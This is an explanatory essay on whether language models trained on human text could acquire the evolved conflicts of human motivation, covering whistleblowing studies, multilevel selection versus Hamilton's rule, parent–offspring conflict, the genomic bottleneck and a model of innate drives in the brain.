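# Whether an AI Trained on Human Data Could Reproduce the Evolved Contradictions of Human Motivation

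## What the question asks

Human motives often conflict, and biologists and psychologists have traced part of this conflict to natural selection. Language models, the computer systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, did not evolve by natural selection, but developers train them on enormous amounts of writing by people with these conflicting motives. Researchers disagree about whether a model can acquire the conflicts from that writing, partly because people use the word "reproduce" to mean at least three different things.

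### The friend who steals

A worker checking invoices discovers that a close friend has been stealing from their employer. Loyalty is a reason to stay silent or talk to the friend privately, while fairness is a reason to report the theft, since the rest of the staff follow the rules and get less. Fear is a reason for either choice, because the friend may retaliate if reported and the employer may treat a silent witness as an accomplice. Self-interest doesn't settle the matter either, because a report could win the manager's trust but lose the worker an old ally.

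Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked 83 people online about something close to this case. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report someone for each of seven offences, such as embezzling $1,000 from the workplace. The average rating fell from 5.32 for a stranger to 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a close relative. People may flatter themselves when answering about imagined crimes. But the same people rated all four relationships, so differences between strict and lenient participants can't explain the fall.

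In a follow-up, 142 other participants first wrote short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who had praised justice then rated their willingness to report a friend at 4.65, compared with 3.96 for those who had praised loyalty. For strangers, the essays made almost no difference (5.48 against 5.37). The participants might have guessed what the experimenters wanted, so Waytz and colleagues repeated the experiment with the essays presented as a separate study, and found a similar but weaker effect. The essays probably changed how much weight participants gave to loyalty and fairness they already had, since a few sentences of writing can hardly have created either in an adult.

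An *evolved contradiction* is a pair of motives in one person, each with an evolutionary explanation, that push the person toward opposite acts in the same situation. The worker's loyalty and fairness qualify if the evolutionary explanations hold up, and there is some reason to think they do. Waytz and colleagues cite findings that children expect fair division before the age of two, that young children share more with family and friends than with strangers, and that other primates show precursors of both tendencies. These findings make an inherited basis likely but don't establish why selection favoured these tendencies. The biologist Edward O. Wilson attributed the struggle of "us versus me" to multilevel selection, in which selection acts at once on individuals and on whole groups. Smithsonian Magazine's *Edward O. Wilson’s New Take on Human Nature* describes multilevel selection as sharply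 disputed. The opposed motives can also both be loyalties. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers also weigh one loyalty against another, and the worker may feel bound to the rest of the staff as well as to the friend.

A contradiction in motivation differs from indecision, error and disagreement. A worker who cannot choose between telling the manager by email and telling her in person is undecided, and a coin toss would settle the matter. A contradiction can outlast the decision, so the worker who reports the friend at once may still feel like a traitor a year later. If the worker has misread the invoices, a correct reading removes the whole problem. When the conflict is a contradiction, further facts (the sum was large, the friend was desperate) may well strengthen both sides. If one colleague would report and another would keep quiet, the two disagree, though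 each may be entirely of one mind. The difference between disagreement and contradiction matters a good deal for a model trained on the writing of millions of people, because it could pick up both opinions without containing anything that corresponds to one person who is torn.

### Selection and training

Through natural selection, inherited traits that help their carriers leave more descendants become more common over generations. Biologists call success in surviving and leaving descendants *fitness*. Selection is too slow to guide an animal's daily behavior, but it can produce mechanisms that do. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of taste, which can save an animal from fatal poison by making it spit out a bitter berry. An *innate drive*, such as hunger or pain, is an inherited brain mechanism of this sort that makes some states rewarding or unpleasant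 before any learning.

*Reward* is the signal that makes the behaviour or thought before it more likely to recur. Selection acts on reproduction, but Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that the brain could not reward reproduction itself, because the signal would arrive much too late for a young animal to learn from it. Evolution instead supplied rewards for intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and company. A *desire* is a want, learned through experience of reward, for something the person can think about, such as a promotion. No gene specifies promotions or this particular friend, and the worker's wish to keep the friendship is a desire that grew, over years, on top of much older drives towards company. Drives and desires can conflict. Heylighen describes the brain's value-generating mechanisms as having different concerns and priorities, which conscious reflection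 has to settle by something like a discussion.

A *language model* is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. The first and broadest stage is *pretraining*. A training program gives the network a passage, compares its prediction with the actual continuation, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that continuation more probable. It repeats this across a vast body of mostly human text. This produces a *base model*, which can continue a confession, a staff handbook or a crime novel in the style of each. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, using examples of good answers or reward for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Reward has the same function here as in the brain, but the term does not imply pleasure.

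Heylighen thinks such training resembles natural selection, since both strengthen what succeeds and weaken what fails. But developers and users keep the systems they find useful, whether or not those systems could survive and reproduce on their own. So if a model trained this way has the worker's conflict, the conflict must come from the text or from the examples and rewards of post-training.

### Three senses of "reproduce"

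Suppose a developer announces that a model reproduces the worker's conflict. The claim may be about *prediction*, meaning that the model forecasts what workers in that position do. It may be about *conduct*, meaning that when the model itself works as an accounting agent and finds false invoices from a long-standing colleague, it does what such workers do. Or it may be about *mechanism*, meaning that the model acts that way because something inside it works as loyalty does in the worker, something else works as fairness does, and both affect the outcome.

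A system can predict people's behaviour well and act quite differently itself. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that tested six language models on a version of the case, using 1,296 prompts that varied the seriousness of the crime and the closeness of witness and offender. When asked whether people report the offence, the models said yes about half the time, and less often the closer the tie. They said yes more than nine times in ten when the question was "Do you report it". One of the six, OpenAI's o3-mini, predicted that people would shield a best friend who had committed burglary, and gave loyalty as the reason, but in answer to a separate question it said that reporting the friend was right. These models are well behind those of late 2026, and a model that says yes to a hypothetical question might not act that way. The comparison with people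 was also small (four annotators, 80 scenarios), and the researchers warn that they cannot tell how closely the predictions match real behaviour. But the gap between what the models predicted and what they said they would do does not depend on that comparison, because both come from the models' own answers.

The same gap can arise for a more mundane reason. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which pays out more often until the odds reverse without notice. A program that always guesses "same as last time" predicts an adaptive player fairly well and misses mainly the switch. If the program plays by itself, it tends to keep picking the same option long after the odds have reversed. Its predictions were accurate mainly because it received the player's real choices at every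 step. In the same way, a model could predict a loyal worker's next silence from the previous ones and contain nothing that resembles loyalty.

Matching human conduct does not establish the mechanism behind it. Imagine an agent that shields its colleague about as often as people do, and more readily for small thefts than for large ones. It may have two opposed motives, or it may have learned a single rule about how characters in stories treat their friends. Cognitive scientists call two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent*, in Pylyshyn's original sense, if they also compute those outputs in the same way. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, consider Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for comparing a brain with a computer, since the two share neither algorithm nor architecture. They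 propose a coarser comparison based on features of the process, such as trial and revision.

A similarly coarse standard seems right for motives, one that doesn't require a language model to have glands. But "the same kind of mechanism" ought to require at least that loyalty and fairness exist in the system as separate influences, so that one can grow stronger while the other stays the same. How much more it should require is disputed, though requiring a living body would rule out a language model by definition.

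Models and people can reach similar moral verdicts while attributing different motives to the person they judge. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two groups of people who had judged a physician for either keeping silent about fraudulent billing or disclosing it. Most of the models, like the people, rated the physician's character higher after disclosure. In the smaller human group, though, disclosure left the physician's perceived wish to help others almost unchanged (−0.01 on a six-point scale) and raised perceived hostility by 0.66. All five models credited the discloser with a greater wish to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and showed no consistent change in hostility. The result is a good reason not to infer motives from verdicts, although these are motives attributed to someone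 else, and Wu and Dreher note that the ratings do not reveal the computation behind them.

Arguments on this subject easily slide from one sense to another. For example, The Humanist's *The Relationship of Artificial Intelligence and Religion to Secular Morality* doubts that present AI will be able to judge fairness, then observes that fairness results from an evolutionary process. That origin may well bear on mechanism, but it does not settle whether a system could predict, or even match, what people call fair.

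### The two positions

Those who think an AI could not reproduce the contradictions point first to the history behind them. Human motives are *contingent*: they depended on particular ancestors, climates, diseases and accidents, and a second run could have ended differently. If no algorithm can simulate that history, nobody can compute its product by running it again. They also argue that motives can't be separated from the living body. The worker's fear, for example, is the state of a body that can go hungry and be left alone. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while an algorithm receives its target from outside. Heylighen likewise says language models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. On this view, more text would not help, because a model trained on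 a million stories of betrayed friends would learn descriptions of the motives without having them. The text is also only what remains after the struggle has ended. As Richardson and colleagues point out, finished writing rarely records the abandoned attempts and the slow shaping of judgement behind it.

The opposing position accepts this evolutionary history but denies that it has to be repeated, because billions of people already have the motives it produced. A child learns the irregular verbs of English without living through the centuries that made them irregular. Motives similarly leave evidence in letters, court records, advice columns and novels. Conflicts may leave clearer evidence than settled preferences do, because people agonise over them at length and because the balance shifts in regular ways, as it did when Waytz and colleagues' participants considered friends instead of strangers.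 A network will predict the worker's next sentence better if it tracks both conflicting motives, so training favours whatever inside the network tracks them. Heylighen also supports this side, arguing that models implicitly absorb human values from text and can imitate human value judgements with remarkable fidelity. Researchers further trained a language model, Centaur, on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. According to *Centaur* (2024), it predicts human behaviour it has not seen better than the models psychologists built for particular tasks. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) makes the bolder claim that such models can generate fresh data "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior".

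Each position depends on a premise that its supporters tend to leave unstated. One side argues that an AI cannot have contradictory human motives because the evolutionary history that produced them cannot be simulated. This follows only if no other process could produce them. The other side argues that an AI can learn these motives from the traces they leave in human data, which assumes that different motives leave different traces. That is far from obvious, since a worker may stay silent out of loyalty or fear, and the silence is the same either way.

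### What would count as evidence

Good prediction alone favours neither side, because someone who thinks the evolutionary history is indispensable can accept that a model predicts well without it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this point about Centaur, whose critics take its success as evidence of adequacy at the level of inputs and outputs, but not of a plausible cognitive mechanism. A model's own behaviour is a harder test, and the results so far are mixed. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play the reversal game by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never abandoned the option that had stopped giving rewards.

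The best evidence for learning from data would be a model that, in an unfamiliar situation, traded loyalty against fairness in its own behavior as people do. Experimenters would test this by varying the sum stolen, the length of the friendship and the risk of discovery one at a time. To identify the mechanism, researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings. If they could weaken whatever underlies loyalty in the network, and the model then reported friends more often but strangers no more than before, that would be strong evidence that loyalty and fairness are separable motives. The result would resemble the essays' effect on Waytz and colleagues' participants.

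The claim that no amount of training can replace evolutionary history would be stronger if models kept failing as they grew and trained on more data, especially if what they lacked was something people seldom write down. It would also be stronger if a model showed loyalty whenever a prompt described a friend but never toward an actual long-term partner. One model's failure would prove little, because the claim covers any amount of training. For the same reason, one model that clearly reproduced the underlying mechanism would refute it.

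*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) states as a general rule that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, while different behaviour does imply different mechanisms. The first claim is sound, but the second does not reliably hold for motives, since two siblings with the same drives and different friends may treat the same theft quite differently. A model's written account of being torn should count for little on either side, because Richardson and colleagues note that such reasoning often fails to reflect the computation that produced the answer. Heylighen remarks that people also regularly invent plausible explanations for their reactions, so the worker's story about the silence needs checking against what the worker does next.

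## How natural selection gives one person opposed motives

Natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, yet it has produced people who care about food, rank, friends and fair shares. The worker who has found the false invoices, for example, does not ask which choice would leave more descendants. People can have opposed motives because what they want differs from what selection favours.

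### Many short-range motives

Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, approaches the gap by imagining evolution as a designer, while warning that this is only a metaphor because evolution has no purpose. The designer might give an agent an instruction for every situation. That works in a small world, but a rich one has more situations than any list can cover, and a small difference in circumstances can change which act is best. The agent is then like a minor character in an old video game, who seems intelligent until something unforeseen happens and then gets stuck in a loop.

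So the agent has to make its own decisions, and it needs a standard for making them. An animal that used the designer's own goal would have to estimate how each possible act affected its chances of reproducing, then choose the best. Page considers this absurdly demanding for a nervous system of limited capacity. Sharing one meal may affect how many grandchildren someone has, but only through decades of friendships and illnesses that nobody could forecast.

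Evolution gave animals intermediate rewards, such as food and company, that stand in for reproduction. Each reward promotes reproduction only on average, so two of them can conflict. At a waterhole where a predator may be hiding, thirst pushes an antelope forward and fear pushes it back, and the antelope can't calculate which choice would leave it more descendants. Any agent with several short-range motives will have this simple kind of contradiction. Such conflicts don't explain why people also want to help others even when it leaves them worse off themselves.

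### Altruism in two groups

Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises someone else's, whatever the actor feels. Natural selection should seemingly remove such acts. In *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (2008), the biologists David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson trace one explanation of why they persist to Charles Darwin. Darwin thought that high moral standards gave a man little or no advantage over others in his own tribe, but gave a tribe with many such men an immense advantage over other tribes. Multilevel selection is the general form of this idea.

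A small calculation shows how both can happen together. There are two groups of 100 people, one with 20 altruists and the other with 80. Everyone would have 10 offspring if nobody helped. Each altruist has 1 fewer offspring as a result of helping, and the other 99 members of the group have 5 more in total, shared equally. Offspring have the same trait as their parents.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
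|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

In both groups the altruists do worse than their neighbours, who receive help without giving any, so the altruists' share falls. But the second group produces more offspring, and most of them are altruists, so the altruists' overall share rises. If each group had kept its original mix, the overall share would have risen by 3.0 percentage points, to 53.0%. Selection within the groups reduces that rise by 1.4 points. Wilson and Wilson likewise describe the total change as the sum of two forces that often point in different directions.

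The result depends heavily on how different the groups are. With 40 altruists in one group and 60 in the other, and everything else unchanged, the altruists' overall share falls from 50% to 48.2%. Their share rises only if the split is more uneven than about 27 and 73. Even with 20 and 80, the gain would not last if the groups stayed apart, because altruists would decline within each group until none remained. For the gain to last, people would have to mix from time to time and form new groups in which altruists again ended up mostly with other altruists.

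For these reasons, the biologist George C. Williams argued in 1966 that selection between groups is almost always too weak to matter, and most of the field agreed. Wilson and Wilson reply that the early models assumed this weakness, because groups in them differed only by chance in who joined. In later simulations, individuals that followed simple local rules sorted themselves into patches. In one, animals that bred with restraint survived alongside greedy ones because the greedy ones kept exhausting their own food. Such models show that selection between groups can be strong, but not that it was strong among human ancestors.

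### Wilson's war within

Edward O. Wilson argued that selection between individuals and selection between groups left people with conflicting motives. "Within groups, selfish individuals win", he told Zimmer in *What Does E.O. Wilson Mean By a “Social Conquest of the Earth”*, but altruistic groups beat selfish ones. He said "we're hung in the balance" and will never reach either extreme, because complete altruism would make people something like ants and complete selfishness would dissolve society. His book *The Social Conquest of Earth*, as quoted by The Wrath-Bearing Tree (2016), describes an "unavoidable and perpetual war" between honour, virtue and duty on one side and selfishness, cowardice and hypocrisy on the other. In a later book, excerpted in The Dish's *Don’t Keep Your Cool* (2014), Wilson wrote that the two levels of selection produced "an unstable mix of innate emotional responses"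 and an inner conflict in everyone except psychopaths.

The worked example does not explain how one person comes to have opposed motives, because a hundred people always help, a hundred never do, and nobody is torn. Wilson's interview in Slate's *Altruism and the New Enlightenment* (2012) skips the same step, moving within a few lines from a mix of selfishness and altruism "among the members of a society" to conflicted emotions as the foundation of human existence. The American Scholar's *All for One and One for All?*, a review by the biologist Francisco Ayala, presumably supplies the missing step when it reports Wilson's view that the human genome is a chimera, with one part shaped by the success of individuals and another by the success of their groups. Since everyone inherits some of each part, everyone has both kinds of motive.

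Multilevel selection could explain why people have both generous and selfish impulses, but not why those impulses stay separate instead of merging into a single moderate disposition. Opposed selection pressures often produce a compromise. If very small and very large babies both die more often, for example, selection favours babies of middling size. People might likewise have evolved to be moderately generous and feel no conflict about it.

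Wilson's division of motives into vices from individual selection and virtues from group selection is also too simple, even by his own account. In the Slate interview, he attributes tribalism and religious strife to competition between groups and says that such intense instincts could have evolved in no other way. The worker's loyalty is also hard to classify. Two friends are a small group inside a larger one, and shielding the friend helps the pair but harms the rest of the staff. Loyalty can therefore count as a group virtue or as shared selfishness, depending on which group one considers.

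### Hamilton's rule and the reply in *Nature*

Most evolutionary biologists instead explain altruism with an idea William Hamilton put forward in the 1960s, that an animal can pass on its genes by helping others that carry the same ones. *Hamilton's rule* says that selection favours a behaviour if *rb* − *c* > 0, where *c* is the cost to the actor's fitness, *b* is the benefit to the recipient's, and *r* is the genetic relatedness between the two. For full siblings *r* is one half, so selection favours helping a brother or sister if the benefit is more than twice the cost. An individual's *inclusive fitness* is its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness.

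Wilson had built much of his career on this idea. In 2010 he and the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita argued in *Nature* that inclusive fitness theory was mathematically flawed and largely superfluous. *Nature* published several critical replies seven months later, and Zimmer, in *Inclusive fitness return to the wrestling ring*, counted 137 signatures on the first. That reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011), denied that the theory needs the restrictive assumptions Nowak and his co-authors attributed to it, such as weak selection or interactions only in pairs. It also cited the theory's success in studies of how much animals invest in sons versus daughters, where it had explained up to 96% of the variation between species and 66% within them. The average study in ecology and evolution explains 5.4%.

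The number of signatures proves little, but the predictions are a strong argument for using Hamilton's approach as a tool. However, those predictions concern the sex ratios of wasps and mites, and neither side has anything as exact about human conscience.

The two accounts may be compatible. In the modern rule, relatedness (*r*) is a statistical measure of how much more likely carriers of a gene are than non-carriers to interact with other carriers. Family ties are the usual cause but not the only one. In the two groups of 100, altruists make up 67.7% of the average altruist's neighbours and 32.3% of the average non-altruist's, so *r* is about 0.354. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, *rb* − *c* comes to 0.77, which is the gap in the table between 12.38 offspring for an altruist and 11.62 for a non-altruist. The rule also gives the same overall rise of 1.6 points, without a term for competition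 between groups.

*Price's equation made clear* derives Hamilton's rule from George Price's general formula for evolutionary change. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, explain that the same formula can be divided into effects within and between groups. Most biologists therefore regard the two accounts as formally equivalent. Kramer and Meunier add that the proof covers cases where a group's success is measured by its members' offspring, as in the example, but not cases where whole groups start new groups. They also note that the division by groups requires that nobody belong to two groups at once, which makes it hard to apply to a worker who belongs to both a friendship and a firm.

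Some researchers reject the equivalence outright. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, argues that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong. That is a minority view, but few specialists accept the equivalence without conditions. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, classified 68 modelling studies that discuss the question. Of these, 39 gave a mixed or case-dependent answer, 14 accepted the mathematics but held that the two accounts explain different things, only 12 affirmed equivalence without such reservations, and 3 denied it. One author made all the coding decisions, so the exact counts are uncertain.

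Even if Wilson's theory is wrong, the inner conflict could still exist, because his opponents' theory also allows for it. Hamilton's rule compares a loss to oneself with a benefit to others, and selection can equip an animal with concern for both. This concern can extend to unrelated friends, because helping someone who later returns the favour can benefit the helper. Smithsonian Magazine notes that the psychologist Steven Pinker, who rejects group selection, also describes human nature as a mixture of the compassionate and the pitiless. The claim that there is a single, fixed conflict between self and group would fail with Wilson's theory. Hamilton's approach suggests many conflicts, one for each kind of relationship.

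### Parents, children and genes

Robert Trivers applied Hamilton's rule to families in 1974. A mother is equally related to all her children, by one half, while a child is related to itself by 1 and to a full sibling by one half. Suppose another month of nursing would raise a toddler's fitness by 3 units and reduce a future full sibling's by 4. The extra month would be a net loss for the mother's genes, since half of 3 is less than half of 4, but a net gain for the toddler's, since 3 is more than half of 4. Their genetic interests conflict whenever the sibling's loss is between one and two times the toddler's gain. If the sibling will have a different father, the toddler's relatedness to it drops to one quarter, and the upper limit rises to four times the gain.

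A child can internalize part of a conflict with a parent, such as the one over weaning. Suppose a toy is worth 2 to a girl and 3 to her brother. Their mother does better if the girl gives it to him, but the girl's own genes do better if she keeps it, because her brother's benefit counts only half as much for them, or 1.5. Trivers expected parents to raise their children to be more generous to one another than the children were inclined to be. A girl who has learned this generosity but still wants the toy has two opposed motives, and the motive to share began as her mother's interest.

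David Haig, an evolutionary biologist, extended the arithmetic to the genes within one person. A woman's half-sister on her mother's side has a one-half chance of carrying each gene the woman got from her mother, but does not share those she got from her father. If helping the half-sister reduces the woman's own reproduction by 1 unit and increases the half-sister's by 3, the genes from the mother have a net gain of half a unit and those from the father lose a whole one. Ordinary genes work the same way whichever parent they came from, so selection acts on the average of the two, a loss of one quarter. But some genes are active only when they come from the mother, and others only when they come from the father. Biologists call this *genomic imprinting*, and it means selection can favor opposite effects in the two sets.

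The clearest evidence concerns growth before birth. In mice and humans, the foetus uses the copy of a growth-factor gene inherited from its father, while the copy from its mother is silent. This pattern, called genomic imprinting, is what we would expect if the father's genes gain more than the mother's when a foetus takes a great deal from her. Abbot and colleagues list parent–offspring conflict and genomic imprinting among the areas where both observation and experiment have tested inclusive fitness theory. However, evidence about foetal growth is far from showing that people have conflicting motives for the same reason. Imprinted genes are also active in the brain, but it is unknown whether they have ever made anyone feel pulled in two directions.

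### Old motives in new conditions

Motives that once led to the same behavior can conflict when the environment changes. Where sugar was scarce, a taste for sweet things and an interest in staying healthy both led people to eat fruit, but in a supermarket the two motives conflict. Biologists call such a gap between the conditions that shaped a trait and those its bearer lives in *evolutionary mismatch*, and Wilson was referring to the same thing when he told Slate that people have "Paleolithic emotions" and "godlike technology".

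School is a milder example. Bjorklund (2026), in *Is Evolutionary Educational Psychology Relevant in the Age of AI?*, distinguishes abilities that children develop by exploring, imitating and playing from skills their ancestors never had, such as reading and arithmetic. A pupil may sincerely want to pass an examination and still find it nearly impossible to sit still for it. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, argues that modern technology widens the mismatch between evolved motives and modern life, because competition rewards whatever scores best on some simple measure of success, with an intensity that has no clear precedent in evolution. A company that sells snacks or videos by measuring what people cannot resist would be an example.

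Mismatch may also contribute to the worker's conflict. In a small band, a thief's victims would have been relatives and companions, and concern for them would have drawn on the same feelings as concern for a friend. In a large company, the victims are shareholders and colleagues on another floor, so affection adds much less to the worker's sense of fairness. This is a guess about how ancestral groups lived, and it is hard to check. Mismatch also can't fully explain inner conflict, since the antelope at the waterhole has conflicting motives in the same conditions its ancestors faced.

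### Why a divided mind can work well

Natural selection would not necessarily merge a person's separate motives into one well-balanced judgement, even though internal conflict looks wasteful. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making systems mathematically. They found that, under realistic physical limits, the best possible design can consist of parts that pursue different ends and conflict with one another, even though the whole serves a single purpose. Conflict can therefore arise "even when natural selection acts on the level of the collective only".

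This argument depends on the brain's limited capacity. A brain with unlimited capacity could compute the best act directly and would have no use for conflicting parts. A limited brain has to build its decisions out of simple components, each of which responds to a fraction of what matters, and the best set of such components may include some that conflict. If this is right, inner conflict can arise without Wilson's two levels of selection. It remains open whether the human brain works this way, since the result shows only that an optimal brain can.

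Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, tested a related idea with simulated animals that had to keep several bodily needs satisfied at once. One kind of agent learned from a single score that combined all its needs. The other kind consisted of sub-agents that each learned about one need and competed over what to do next, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises. The divided agents coped better when the environment changed, and they kept their advantage as the number of needs grew. They also explored more, without being instructed to.

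Competing drives lead the agent to explore. When thirst is strongest, the agent goes to places where hunger would never have taken it, and the part that tracks food learns what is there. Separate learners also have an easier task, because the one that tracks water has to learn only where water is. An agent with a single combined score must learn what each place is worth for every mixture of thirst, hunger and cold. If the rains fail, only the water learner's knowledge goes out of date.

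Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the same principles may explain why people have so often described themselves as made up of several selves. The simulations support part of this by giving a good reason for motives to stay separate, which Wilson's argument lacked. But the agents had only their own needs, and once a sub-agent lost a contest, that contest was over. The simulations included nothing like concern for a friend, or like a worker who reports the theft and is still ashamed a year later.

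Evolutionary history may be a simpler reason for the division. Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions* describes the brain as "a machine built of conflicting parts", with several overlapping ways of dealing with the same problem. Selection can only modify what already exists, so a newer way of handling a problem tends to operate alongside the older one. On this view, some of the conflict is useful and some is merely left over, and the two are hard to tell apart.

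### By-products and culture

One objection is that many of these contradictions did not really evolve, because the clash between motives is only a by-product. Selection favoured loyalty because loyal people kept their allies, and fairness because fair people were welcome partners, but nobody's ancestors benefited from the conflict between the two. That may well be right, but a contradiction still counts as evolved if each motive has an evolutionary explanation, even if the conflict does not. The objection does count against Wilson, who in the passage quoted by The Dish called the inner conflict "necessary for survival of the species", a claim that the arithmetic of altruism does not support.

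The objection is stronger when one of the motives is itself a by-product. Selection never favoured reading, but people read fluently by using older abilities for a new purpose. The urge to report a theft might likewise be little more than an old fear of punishment applied to office rules, and the worker's conflict would then be between loyalty and fear. Wilson and Wilson think it unlikely that the habits that hold a group together arose as a side effect of selection for individual advantage, but this is an argument from plausibility. Waytz and colleagues cite better evidence from very young children, which is better because such children know very little about rules.

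Culture is the most serious rival explanation. Groups differ in their norms as well as their genes, and people can copy the norms of groups that prosper, a process called *cultural group selection*. The main weakness of the genetic version is that it needs groups as different as 27 and 73, and neighbouring peoples who intermarry seldom differ that much in their genes. The cultural version avoids this problem because such peoples can easily differ that much in what they teach their children and punish in adults. Smith's *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* reviews the evidence that this process shaped human cooperation. In a commentary on that paper, van Veelen argues that inclusive fitness has little bearing on much of the evidence.

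Some contradictions are cultural on both sides. A priest who learns of a crime in confession may owe silence to the church and testimony to the court, and neither duty has its own evolutionary explanation. The worker's case is only partly cultural. Accounts, employers, reporting procedures and the idea that one owes honesty to a company are recent inventions, but findings on children and other primates suggest that attachment to a friend and resentment of unequal shares are much older. Culture probably has a large influence on who counts as a friend, how large a theft a friend may be forgiven, and which of the two motives people admire.

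This division affects what a machine could learn. Every child has had to learn whatever part of fairness is cultural through other people's stories, rebukes and example, so that part has already passed between people many times. The older part has never had to pass between people this way, because each child inherits its beginnings in the genome.

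## How genes and learning build motives in a brain

Any contribution natural selection made to the worker's loyalty came through the DNA in a single fertilised egg. That DNA was far too short to describe the adult brain in which loyalty and fairness conflict, so most of that brain's wiring, and most of its motives, must have come from inherited rules working together with experience.

### The genome and the wiring diagram

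The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, so the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which one nerve cell influences another. Much of what a person knows and wants depends on which cells connect and how strongly.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated how much information a complete list of these connections would take. Identifying one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so 100 trillion synapses need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome did nothing except wire the brain. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. Its size is uncertain because the number of synapses is uncertain. *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and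 Non-Living Systems* (2023) gives an average of 7,000 for each of 86 billion neurons, which would make the mismatch about six times larger.

A small animal's genome has room to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them would fill at most 90,000 of the 200 million bits in its genome. The human genome is too small to list every connection in a human brain, so it has to encode rules instead. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

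Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, because short rules can build elaborate abilities. For example, related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with artificial networks. The researchers trained one network, with about 600,000 adjustable numbers, to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000, served as its genome. This small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large one and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the two in alternation, then used the small network to build a fresh copy of the large one. The copy recognised 94% of digits before any training of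 its own, compared with 10% for guessing and 98% for a fully trained network. With a still smaller genome, compressed about a thousandfold, the copy recognised 79%.

The experiment shows that a working ability can be encoded much more compactly than the network that carries it out, although recognising digits is not a motive and these compressions are far milder than the one a human genome would need. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found, in a different kind of network, that strict compression need not impair performance. The inherited ability can be quite specialised. When Shuvaev and colleagues gave the digit network pictures of clothing, it learned them slightly more slowly than a network that started from scratch.

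*Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that random variation during development, along with the environment, affects the brain's wiring in ways that nobody could predict from the genome. Even identical twins therefore have different brains.

### A learning part and a steering part

If genes can't list the connections behind a motive, they might still specify a few circuits that guide what the rest of the brain learns to want. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, develops this idea in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into a *learning part* and a *steering part*. According to a 2025 version of the paper, the learning part includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Genes set its large-scale layout, but its detailed connections start out more or less random and come to store knowledge through experience. Genes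 specify the circuits of the steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, in much more detail.

In this scheme, innate drives are circuits in the steering part, while desires form in the learning part. Byrnes explains in a companion essay, *Social drives 1* (2025), that a concept active just before a reward comes to seem good in itself, and stops seeming good if the reward no longer follows. The worker's wish to keep the friend would fade if their lunches together stopped being pleasant.

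The difficulty is explaining how the steering part can react to anything the learning part knows. Suppose a colleague calls the worker a coward. The worker's ears receive only sound, and recognising an insult takes years of learning about language and people. The resulting concept is a pattern of activity in the cortex whose exact location and code differ from person to person. Yet the worker's heart races, which means that a circuit laid down by genes has responded to an unlabelled concept the brain formed decades later. Byrnes calls the question of how this is possible the *symbol grounding problem*.

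Byrnes's proposed answer starts with innate detectors. The brainstem reacts to crude sensory patterns, such as a spider's skittering movement. Other detectors respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. In his account, these trigger a *social attention reflex*, a quick, involuntary shift of attention.

The brain then extends these reactions to things it cannot currently sense. It does this with what Byrnes calls a *short-term predictor*, a small learning circuit that receives signals from the learning part and learns to predict one reaction of the steering part. The predictor strengthens its links to whatever patterns were active when the reaction occurred, so genes don't need to specify where the concept of a spider will be. After enough encounters with spiders, the concept alone activates the predictor, which can set off the reaction. People can therefore shudder when told there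 is a spider behind them. Similarly, thinking of an absent friend can set off the social attention reflex.
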